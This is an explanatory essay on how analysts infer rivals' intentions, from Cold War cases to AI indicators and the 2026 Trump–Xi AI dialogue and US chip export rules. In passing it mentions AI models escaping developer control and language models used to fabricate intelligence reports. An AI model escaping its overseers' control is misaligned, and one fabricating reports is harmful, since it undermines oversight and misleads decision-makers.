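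In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the US government, found the meat explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city to investigate. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), the team showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military compound, and that livestock had died further along the same line. Contaminated meat would have made people ill wherever they bought it, regardless of wind direction.

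Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged it in 1992. Outsiders had found the programme difficult to detect because equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and because biological weapons factories have no distinctive structure comparable to a missile launch pad.

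The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and then destroyed its stockpile. In his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), Alibek wrote that he and his Soviet colleagues didn't believe it. The Americans had given up these weapons without convincing Moscow, whereas Washington had believed a false Soviet claim about missiles.

Asking what a speaker gains from being believed helps more than applying a single rule for discounting a rival's claims, because no such rule would have worked in both cases. An analyst who learned from the missile gap that Soviet leaders exaggerated their military efforts would have been badly wrong about anthrax. Khrushchev wanted the West to fear his missiles, while the officials running Biopreparat wanted to hide that they were breaking a treaty. Governments and companies can have both motives about AI. They may exaggerate their progress to attract investors or deter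 a rival, and understate it to avoid regulation, export controls or sabotage.

### Which evidence changed minds in the White House

Good evidence of a rival's plans is of little use if officials pay attention to something else. In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) measured what influenced the White House during the Berlin crisis of 1958–63, when Khrushchev repeatedly threatened to end Western access to West Berlin. They used more than 18,000 declassified documents. Private statements came from 3,977 State Department documents, mostly cables reporting what Soviet officials had said. Public statements came from 10,715 CIA translations of Soviet broadcasts and press releases. Another 3,726 documents recorded what people in the White House were thinking.

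The researchers divided the documents into passages of about 300 words, read 1,909 of them, and marked whether each indicated that the Soviets were willing to use force over Berlin. They used these examples to train a computer model, which classified the rest. To identify hostile events, they searched the New York Times and found 91, including seven nuclear or missile tests and the building of the Berlin Wall. They then checked whether the White House produced more documents expressing concern in weeks with more threats or hostile events.

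In Katagiri and Min's study, actions had a larger effect on White House documents than private or public threats. In the April 2018 draft, which gives the full figures, one hostile event eventually raised the number of White House documents expressing worry by about 12 percent of the weekly average. A private threat from a senior Soviet official raised it by about 5 percent. The estimate for a public threat was about 3 percent, too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. The average was only about 2.5 documents a week, so even a hostile event added less than a third of a document. The published version ranks the three in the same order.

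The Berlin study attributes the weakness of public threats to noise. Leaders speaking in public address several audiences, so their statements vary more and officials find it harder to pick out the ones meant for them. This explanation fits statements about the AI race, which also have many audiences, but the Berlin results should be applied with care. In 81 of the 91 hostile events, someone had stopped or detained a military convoy or transport, which is a much more direct message than building a data centre. The study also measured threats, so it can't show whether reassurance works better in private than in public. Its method assumes that when Soviet threats and White House worries rose together, the threats had caused the worries.

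The study also does not show that the White House was right to be influenced. Katagiri and Min describe a case in which a dramatic action misled its audience. In October 1973, during a war in the Middle East, the United States put its forces on alert worldwide to show Soviet leaders its resolve. Many were baffled, and some concluded that Nixon wanted to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal. Katagiri and Min also say that American officials understood Soviet capabilities much better than Soviet intentions. This is often true, but for the first three years of the Berlin crisis those officials overestimated the Soviet ICBM force many times over.

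The political scientist Yarhi-Milo found that leaders and intelligence agencies rely on different evidence to judge a rival's intentions. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), she used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how British officials judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and how the Carter and second Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. The leaders gave great weight to vivid impressions, above all from personal meetings, and interpreted other evidence through what they already believed, while the agencies mostly counted weapons.

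Some leaders have judged rivals' intentions partly from personal contact. Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped persuade him that Soviet aims had changed, but his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, saw Gorbachev make the same major concessions and never changed his mind. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, drew on Hitler's private assurances, with disastrous results. Even a CIA director could defer to a president's personal contact with a rival. Stansfield Turner recalled that when he briefed Jimmy Carter about the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, he had to acknowledge that Carter had met Brezhnev and he hadn't.

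Counting weapons could also mislead. In April 1938 Britain's military chiefs estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, and they tended to infer from such figures that Hitler would wait, but he invaded Poland in September 1939. American agencies sometimes used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then treated those estimates as evidence of Soviet intentions.

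Yarhi-Milo did not try to determine which observers had judged their adversaries correctly, and all three of her cases concern democracies judging dictatorships. Her findings still suggest two likely errors in judging a rival's AI plans. Presidents who meet may trust their impressions of each other too much, and analysts who can count chips may assume that a country with many of them has decided to race.

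### What can be observed about AI plans

Indicators, which Jervis called indices, are evidence about plans that is hard to fake. The most useful ones for AI come from what large projects need and the precautions people take around them.

| Indicator | What it can reveal | How it can mislead | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | The most computing a buyer could do | Buyers may stockpile chips or rent them out, and smuggled chips don't appear in sales records | Chip makers and customs officials; investors see company totals |
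| Data centres and power | Where large-scale computing will be possible, and roughly when | The same building can train models, serve customers or stand half empty | Anyone with satellite images or building permits; grid operators see the power used |
| Training compute | The effort behind a particular model | Outsiders usually have to estimate it, and better algorithms need less | The developer and sometimes its cloud provider |
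| Hiring | The skills an organisation expects to need | Some advertised jobs stay empty, and secret projects recruit quietly | Anyone can read job adverts; colleagues notice who leaves |
| Budgets | What a government or company will pay for when money is limited | Announced money may go unspent, and governments can hide spending | Legislators and auditors; the public where accounts are open |
| Procurement notices | What an agency wants to buy, often in technical detail | Agencies don't receive everything they request, and they buy sensitive items in secret | Suppliers and often anyone online |
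| Secrecy and travel rules | What people in charge think is worth protecting | Companies guard commercial secrets too, and fear of spies can look like preparation for a race | Employees, foreign colleagues and journalists |

Outsiders can see more of this than they could of the Soviet missile programme. Epoch AI, for example, uses satellite images and building permits to estimate the size and power of large data centres. But a building's capacity is only the first step towards estimating training compute, for which the usual formula is:

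training compute = number of chips × calculations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

Satellite images can suggest how much power a data centre can draw, but they don't show how many of its chips are training a model or for how long. Suppose a hypothetical data centre can draw 100 megawatts, enough for about 70,000 chips that each use 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and achieves 40 percent of that speed during 90 days of training, the total is about 2.2 × 10²⁶ calculations. If half of the chips were serving customers instead and the training lasted only 45 days, the total would be a quarter of that.

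An analyst should report training compute as a range, and the range should be wider for a secret government project than for a company that sells its models to the public. If a country short of chips has better algorithms, it may need fewer chips to build a leading model than its rivals think.

Budgets and procurement notices reflect an organisation's decisions more closely than its public claims do, because somebody had to choose one purchase over another. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a study by researchers at CSET, found 343 contracts for AI equipment in a search of more than 66,000 Chinese military purchasing records. Those records would not have included classified purchases. Governments can also hide large sums. During the Second World War, most members of the US Congress didn't know that they were funding an atomic bomb at a cost of nearly $2 billion.

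Jervis warned that publishing what an indicator reveals about a rival's plans can also make the indicator useless. In 2023, for example, the Wall Street Journal reported that studies by American think tanks, including CSET, had helped prompt Beijing to restrict foreign access to Chinese databases.

Secrecy can be a sign of a rival's real plans. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing research on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb, and he was right. If AI companies stopped publishing today, their silence would be harder to interpret, because they also have commercial reasons for it.

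Travel rules are ambiguous for the same reason. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The instruction shows that Beijing considers their knowledge valuable. Beijing might have been protecting an effort to reach superintelligence first, but it might also have been protecting an ordinary commercial industry, or have feared that the United States would detain someone.

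### What the indicators miss

Some proposals for keeping the peace depend on states seeing their rivals' AI progress clearly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state that detected a rival's bid for AI dominance would sabotage it, and that the expectation of sabotage would deter such bids. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that neither the United States nor China can monitor the other well enough for this to be safe.

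The article describes two ways the US could misjudge China's AI progress. US officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when it was actually preparing a national cloud computing service. An attack on China's data centres could then start a conflict based on a mistake. Or US agencies might count the chips correctly but miss a new model design that made those chips far more productive.

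The second error is a serious possibility because algorithms can improve without any visible construction. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a result that took 6,000 chips one year would take about 1,000 the next, so a project could use fewer chips without losing ability.

AI Frontiers gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that appeared in January 2025. R1 needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors, and it surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. But a month earlier, DeepSeek had published a detailed report on the model underlying R1, including its training cost. Officials could have anticipated much of what R1 showed, so the episode is better evidence that governments overlook public information than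 that AI progress can't be observed.

The article's other objections are harder to answer. A breakthrough could happen faster than a government can collect and check intelligence, so officials would have to choose between waiting and attacking on weak evidence. Research is spread across many laboratories, some with several sites, which stretches the agencies watching them. Spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its methods, so the monitoring could worsen the rivalry. A government that feared sabotage would also have a reason to spread false evidence that its programme was behind.

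These objections apply most strongly to whether a rival is about to build superintelligence. They are weaker for more modest questions, such as whether a government has been increasing its AI spending for years or whether its military is buying AI. A large national programme needs people, power and equipment over a long period, and it would be difficult to hide all of them, but the last few months of a successful project might look no different from ordinary research.

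Outsiders also can't test the strongest models at the leading American laboratories, because those models haven't been released. Physical indicators may show that a laboratory is busy, but not what its newest model can do.

Human sources can sometimes fill this gap, as Penkovskiy and Pasechnik did. Mulligan (2026), a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that such sources will become more important. He says intelligence agencies should want to know about, among other things, the performance of advanced models, evasion of export controls and incidents in which people lose control of an AI system. He worries that most intelligence officers would not recognise valuable information about AI if they heard it. He also thinks some AI researchers have doubts about their own work, which could make them willing to talk.

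AI makes human sources harder to trust. An informant who has lost access to secrets can give a language model some names, an organisation's structure and his own past reports, and ask it to invent a plausible new report. He can also generate supporting photographs and documents. Mulligan describes what the technology makes possible and doesn't count actual cases, but the risk is a good reason to check human sources against physical evidence. American analysts had both in 1961, when satellite photographs supported what Penkovskiy had told them.

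### How to weigh the evidence

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), CIA veteran Richards Heuer recommended a method for such problems that he called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists every reasonable explanation before choosing a favourite, asks what each predicts, and gives the most weight to evidence that fits some explanations but not others.

Suppose a government builds a large, heavily guarded data centre and tells its AI researchers not to travel abroad, but says the building is for ordinary businesses. An analyst might consider the three explanations in this table, whose judgements are hypothetical.

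| Evidence | Secret superintelligence project | Commercial cloud service | Military use of existing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large order for advanced chips | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| A public denial of racing | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Limits on researchers' travel | Expected | Possible | Expected |
| Power use that rises and falls with the working day | Unlikely | Expected | Unlikely |
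| Top model designers leave their companies and stop publishing | Expected | Unlikely | Possible |
| Orders for secure links to military bases | Possible | Unlikely | Expected |

The chip order should hardly change the analyst's mind, even though it may be the most alarming item, because all three explanations predict it. The same is true of the public denial, just as a denial moved the estimate by only one percentage point in the earlier Bayesian example. The electricity records and the model designers' movements are much more useful. Similarly, the number of deaths in Sverdlovsk in 1979 could not show whether bad meat or a laboratory leak was the cause, but a map of where the victims had been could.

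The analyst then asks whether the rival could have staged the useful evidence, and at what cost. A government could make a secret project look like a cloud service by running pointless calculations during office hours. That would waste expensive computing time, so a year of this pattern would be stronger evidence of a real cloud service than a few days of it.

Failing to find evidence of a project suggests that it doesn't exist only if the analyst had a good chance of seeing that evidence. The failure to find Soviet launch sites was weak evidence while American aircraft had photographed only part of the country, and became stronger as satellites covered the rest. An analyst who finds no sign of a secret AI project should therefore work out how much of it would have been visible before concluding that there isn't one.

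## What did Washington and Beijing each say they had agreed in 2026?

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. After each meeting, each government gave its own account, called a readout, which the other did not have to approve. If both governments publish the same claim, each has accepted that the other can quote it back later, whereas a claim that only one publishes rests on that government's word.

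The two governments also publish different kinds of documents. The Chinese accounts of the September and November talks report what Xi said, then what Trump said, then what both agreed, so Chinese officials routinely attribute statements to Trump. White House fact sheets list results, which lets American officials leave out any part of a conversation that they don't want to present as a result.

### The sentence both sides published in 2024

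The best precedent is from 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden met Xi in Lima. The White House said the two leaders had affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's account made the same point in almost the same words, and both governments added that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The two accounts are so similar that officials had almost certainly negotiated the wording.

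Relations on nuclear matters were poor at the time. Four months earlier, China had broken off talks on reducing nuclear risks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan (Davenport 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*). Neither side gave anything up by making the statement, and neither offered a way to check it. But it concerned a nuclear launch that no person ordered, which would benefit neither country, and such statements are most believable where interests overlap.

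The commitment was also limited to the decision to use nuclear weapons. It did not cover conventional weapons, or software that warns of an incoming attack or recommends a response.

### Beijing, May 2026

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit, dated 17 May, lists two new boards for trade and investment, an initial Chinese purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm exports, but doesn't mention AI. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

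The agreement was real, although those two texts alone might suggest that Beijing had invented it. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* notes that Guo was confirming what Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said. The White House had left the agreement off its list. The fact sheet's title promised results for American workers, farmers and industry, and a plan to talk about AI would not have helped make that case.

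China left things out too. The White House claimed that Xi had agreed that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearising North Korea. Davenport found that Chinese statements affirmed neither. In September, however, China's own list of agreed results included the point about Iran, reworded to say that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. The list did not mention North Korea's weapons. China was therefore willing to publish a position on Iran four months after omitting it, while its silence on North Korea may have concealed a disagreement, and readers could not have distinguished the two cases from the May texts alone.

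Trump also told reporters that he had raised "denuclearization" with Xi and received a very positive response, but didn't want to say that anyone had made a commitment. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement about the visit.

The accounts did share one phrase. Wang said the presidents had agreed on a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and the White House adopted the phrase, adding that the relationship would rest on fairness and reciprocity. By September the Chinese version had taken up those two terms and added a third, resting on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". In arms control, "strategic stability" usually means that neither side has a reason to strike first. Davenport thinks Beijing's phrase is as much about politics and economics as about the military balance, so the two governments may mean different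 things by it.

### Washington, September 2026

On the morning of 24 September, before the White House talks, Trump wrote on his social network that super intelligence, his name for AI, would be a big topic. He wrote that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." In *‘Always under human control’*, Stan (2026) presented this post alongside the Chinese account of the meeting that followed.

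According to Xinhua's report of the talks, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (Li and Yan, 2026), Xi described both countries as AI powers that compete but can cooperate even more, and said they should not guard against each other. He proposed continuing their AI dialogue and jointly preventing misuse of the technology, and he asked that people keep control of it. Trump replied that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should maintain their dialogue and strengthen cooperation.

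Each side described the other's position in terms that suited itself. The Chinese text gives little support to Trump's claim about China, because Xi was asking for joint work that would go beyond leaving AI as it was. The two accounts are consistent if Trump meant only that neither country wanted new limits on its own industry. He may have known from earlier talks that Beijing would not ask for any, but neither text confirms this.

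The remarks that Chinese officials attributed to Trump are harder to judge. The White House had published no account of its own by the following morning in Washington, so for a time the only official record of what he had told Xi about AI was Chinese. Part of that record proved right when the White House announced a dialogue the next night. The line about strengthening cooperation is less consistent with what Trump said elsewhere. Two days before the talks he had told the United Nations that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control the technology, and two days after them he rejected the idea of pooling the two countries' efforts. He could still have favoured limited cooperation with Xi. The Chinese text may also be a paraphrase, since in it Trump says "artificial intelligence", the term he had just been campaigning to replace.

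The fullest agreement of the year came at the end of the visit, when each government published a list of results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both lists. Xinhua also published the Chinese list, with its eight points of consensus, as *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026).

| Subject | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
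|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to set up a channel for SI incidents | Agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents |
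| What to call the technology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | Nothing on the list |

As in 2024, the two governments' statements are too similar to have been written separately. The governments had agreed on a purpose, a rough date and a channel, but each used its own name for the technology.

Both sides wrote of the "next" exchange because officials had already held one. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place during the latest round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only within those trade talks, since the two governments had already discussed AI's risks and global governance in Geneva in May 2024, according to Sun's *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026). That earlier effort stalled, according to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US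 and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), which calls for future delegations to include technical experts as well as senior officials. Because the 2026 dialogue is a second attempt, its announcement is weaker evidence that the talks will last.

The channel for incidents was newer, but neither government explained what it was for. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House did not define an incident. The Chinese list has no definition either. Before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. That could cover a model that escapes its developer's control or a cyberattack that one government blames on the other, and the two governments might want to be told about very different cases. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue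 amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that nobody had said what each side would have to tell the other.

The Chinese text keeps the AI channel separate from military matters, although some people compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". AI is the seventh of the text's eight points. A separate sentence after the eighth says the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also treats the channel and the military work as two results, and judges that the summit produced no major breakthrough.

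### What to call it, and what it is for

The September texts directly conflict only on what to call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed on "super intelligence". A reporter asked China's foreign ministry about this on 26 September, and Zhao (2026) recorded the answer for the state broadcaster in *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*. The spokesperson said that China attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording. The spokesperson added that the technology was still developing and that the parties could discuss the question further and "seek consensus".

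By speaking of seeking a consensus, the Chinese foreign ministry suggested that the two sides didn't have one yet, since governments don't usually need to seek a consensus they already have. It avoided calling the White House wrong, but its reply was about as close to a correction as a foreign ministry is likely to come the day after a state visit. China's later account of the November meeting is consistent with this reading. In it, Trump speaks of super intelligence (超级智能) while Xi speaks of artificial intelligence (人工智能), which suggests that Beijing accepted the term as Trump's but declined to adopt it.

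The disagreement is partly about what the name implies. A Chinese official who agreed to a "super intelligence dialogue" could seem to have accepted that superintelligence, in the researchers' sense, was near or that China was building it.

The two governments also disagreed about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and he rejected what he called a globalist scheme of control. On 28 September Guo said China was willing to keep talking to the United States about AI, and in the same answer called for a fair system of global governance centred on the United Nations, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), a Japanese-language report. Wang was more explicit on 23 October. He wanted the two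 countries to discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

Wang was asking for almost exactly what Kratsios had ruled out. Both men could still defend the published text, because "exchange views on risks and benefits" lets either side propose rules without committing anyone to them. Such wording makes an agreement easier to reach and postpones the argument about its purpose until the first serious meeting.

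### Shenzhen, November 2026

Nine days before the third meeting, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected it to advance the new dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". This was more specific than anything in the September lists.

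The Chinese account of the meeting on 19 November is less specific. Yang and Wang (2026), in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, report that Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This was one sentence at the end of a long passage on Taiwan, trade, drugs and telephone fraud, whereas in September AI had filled a paragraph. Trump named super intelligence as an area for more cooperation, alongside farm products and energy. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, but the account doesn't specify whether it will cover AI, and it records no commitment about military AI.

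Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) describes a sharper contrast in Shenzhen, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation. The Chinese account of his remarks does not include that warning.

The next day Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had reached an agreement on military AI, which he counted among the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, shows that he described the agreement in three ways in that interview, and they don't mean the same thing.

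| Source | What the statement requires | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, in both governments' accounts, 2024 | Human control | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Xi, in China's accounts, September and November 2026 | Human control | AI in general |
| Bessent, first version | Humans "always" involved | "any military decisions that SI makes" |
| Bessent, second version | SI not "autonomous" | "major military actions" |
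| Bessent, third version | "a human being involved" | The launch of a "major military operation" |

A drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle without human approval would break the first version of Bessent's pledge, but probably not the others, because attacking one vehicle is hardly a major operation. If an officer approved a computer-generated list of 1,000 targets, spending a few seconds on each, a human would have been involved, but many people would deny that a human was in control. Nobody can judge whether either country's military programmes fit the pledge until someone says which version the leaders accepted.

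Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The article's headline, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, presents one official's description as a fact about both leaders.

### How much China's silence counts

No Chinese official seems to have confirmed the military pledge by early December, although a remark at a press briefing would be easy to miss. At least three explanations are plausible. Xi may have agreed to something like the pledge Bessent described and preferred not to publish it. He may have made his general point about human control, and Americans in the room took it to cover weapons. Or Bessent may have made a vague exchange sound more definite than it was, at the end of a trip for which the administration had expected to announce no agreement on tariff cuts.

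China's record helps somewhat in choosing between these. In 2024 Beijing published a sentence on AI and nuclear weapons once officials had settled the wording, so it has no fixed rule against such statements. In May 2026 it confirmed Bessent's report of an AI dialogue within four days of the summit. Both facts make its silence in November a little more significant. The Iran point suggests less should be read into that silence, because China took four months to put it on a list of its own.

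Bayes' rule gives a sense of the scale. Suppose an analyst begins with a 50 percent belief that Xi accepted the pledge roughly as Bessent described it. The analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China would stay silent for two weeks if he had, and a 95 percent chance if he hadn't. These numbers are illustrative. The new probability is:

(0.50 × 0.50) ÷ (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.95) ≈ 0.34

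If the analyst thinks Beijing would keep quiet about a real military commitment 80 percent of the time, the probability that Xi made the pledge is about 0.46, which is hardly a change. Beijing's silence can justify some doubt about the pledge, but not the conclusion that Xi refused it.

The lack of a Chinese denial doesn't support Bessent's account either, because Beijing had good reasons to let the claim stand whether or not it was accurate. A public correction would have embarrassed Trump a few weeks before his next expected meeting with Xi, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. It would also have been odd for China to disown human control over weapons the day after Xi had asked for human control over AI.

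Both governments had announced the November dialogue in advance, but there is no clear public sign that it took place. China's commerce ministry had publicised the September round within days, and Bessent had called the dialogue a purpose of the Shenzhen meeting, so someone would probably have mentioned a successful session. Officials could have met quietly, treated the leaders' own conversation as the next exchange, or let the date slip. A missed date would be the first failure to do something that both texts had promised.

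Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military agreement. In the same interview he said American laboratories had to keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and he defended new limits on China's access to chips. Two governments can consistently compete over a technology while agreeing not to let it start a battle alone, but the claim that they have agreed still depends on his word. If the leaders meet in Miami, the simplest test of the agreement will be whether both governments publish the same sentence about military AI, as they did about nuclear weapons in 2024.

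## Does the US government act as if it were in the race it describes?

The chip limits that Bessent defended after the Shenzhen summit took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump met Xi there. Decisions like this are a better guide to what the US government wants than its promises to win, but they are inconsistent. Ten months earlier, the administration had made it easier to sell powerful AI chips to China.

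### Which race officials describe

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, who introduced the Action Plan, compared the AI race with the space race. They also wrote that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits", as The Hill reported. They were describing a contest for customers as much as for inventions, with no clear end. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was more definite in September 2025. "The metric is market share," he said, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* quotes Sacks as saying that having 80 percent of the world use American technology would count as winning.

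The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, described a race with a different goal, acquiring AGI. The first of the 32 recommendations it made on 19 November 2024 was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for this purpose, according to MeriTalk. The commission can't fund such a programme or give orders to agencies, so its report shows only that the idea had influential supporters. Congress does not appear to have created the programme.

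Many in Washington still saw the AI race as a decisive contest in 2026. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reports that Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs a policy institute, told a congressional hearing that whoever had the best models and infrastructure would probably win "the 21st century".

### Four explanations and what they predict

American officials might talk about a race for several reasons, and each reason would lead them to make different decisions.

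| Explanation | Chips for China | Chips for other countries | Policy at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials expect a decisive race to superintelligence | Sell as little computing power as possible, even at a high cost to American companies | Close indirect routes to China | A large government project, or close control of private laboratories |
| They want market share for American chips and models | Keep selling all but the best | Sell freely | Help companies export |
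| Race language mainly serves deregulation | Restrict little, because export controls are also regulation | Restrict little | Remove rules and resist new ones |
| Agencies disagree, and no single intent exists | Reversals, delays and conflicting rules | The same | Depends on who persuades the president |

Disagreement among agencies could explain almost any set of decisions. That explanation is convincing only if there is separate evidence of a dispute, or if a policy changed without new information about China or the chips.

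### The Biden administration: as large a lead as possible

In 2022 the US government behaved much as the first explanation predicts. For years officials had tried to keep China one or two generations behind in chips. WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* describes how a few officials spent about six months replacing that approach. In September, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said publicly that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

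The first controls followed on 7 October. They blocked sales to China of top chips such as Nvidia's A100, along with tools for making them, according to Axios' *How the U.S. is trying to stay ahead of China* (2023). The White House acted before Japan and the Netherlands, which make some of the most important tools, had agreed to join. It also knew that American companies would lose business. Its willingness to accept that loss makes its statements about the race more credible, and makes the controls hard to explain as an attempt to win market share.

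The administration tightened the controls in October 2023 and December 2024. In the administration's last days, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule. The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the weights of some advanced models (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves).

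Officials often described these controls in public as narrow measures against China's military, but in private they described a broader aim. On 18 January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that every background conversation its journalists had with Biden's senior team "came back to China". The officials also worried about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but they told Axios that they had weighed every move to keep China from winning in AI, and that nothing else mattered.

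Outsiders rarely hear what officials say about the race when they won't be quoted by name. In this case, their comments matched the public line, at least as Sullivan had put it in 2022. If the race had been mainly a public excuse, officials speaking anonymously could have said so. This evidence is limited, because people who brief reporters anonymously still want to influence what is published, and Axios paraphrased the officials without saying how many had spoken. The controls themselves are stronger evidence, and they fit what the officials said.

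Neither the remarks nor the controls prove that the administration expected a decisive race to superintelligence. Officials with quite different expectations about AI could support the controls. According to the same WIRED article, Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, thought military planners would prefer a technologically backward Chinese opponent whether or not AI was about to advance greatly. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that the controls were reportedly motivated in part by a desire to lead in AGI.

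Sullivan also told Axios that Trump should try to work with Xi on a global AI framework. He saw no contradiction between racing China and negotiating with it.

### The Trump administration: chips as something to trade

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to comply with the US export limits of 2023. The Trump administration stopped its sale in April 2025 and promised licences in July, and officials gave different reasons each time. In April the government told Nvidia that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the sales to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets, which many American manufacturers need. He also said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. In August Trump announced that Nvidia would give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales.

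The H20 was as useful for a supercomputer in July as it had been in April, so concern about the chip can't explain the change. Trade bargaining explains it better. A government might sincerely believe it is in a decisive race and still sell chips to its rival because its own factories need the rival's minerals.

Beijing strengthened its position in October 2025 by extending its controls on rare earths. In *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, Froman asked whether Beijing wanted to slow American AI or to gain something to trade at the coming Trump–Xi meeting. On 10 November, after the two leaders agreed a truce, the United States suspended a new export rule for a year (Federal Register, 2025). The rule extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms that they at least half owned.

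Trump announced in December that he would also allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. The terms appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026. Until then, BIS had presumed that it would deny such applications. It would now decide case by case, provided the exporter met certain conditions:

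- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The sales could not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for them.
- An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment.
- Chinese buyers had to screen their customers and keep unauthorised users out, and the exporter had to name certain remote users.

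BIS rates chips by total processing performance, or TPP, which combines speed with the precision of the calculations. The new limit was 21,000. By Nvidia's specifications, the H200 scores about 15,800 and the H20 about 2,400, so the newly permitted H200 was more than six times as powerful on this measure. If American customers had received a million H200s, as many as 500,000 could have gone to China.

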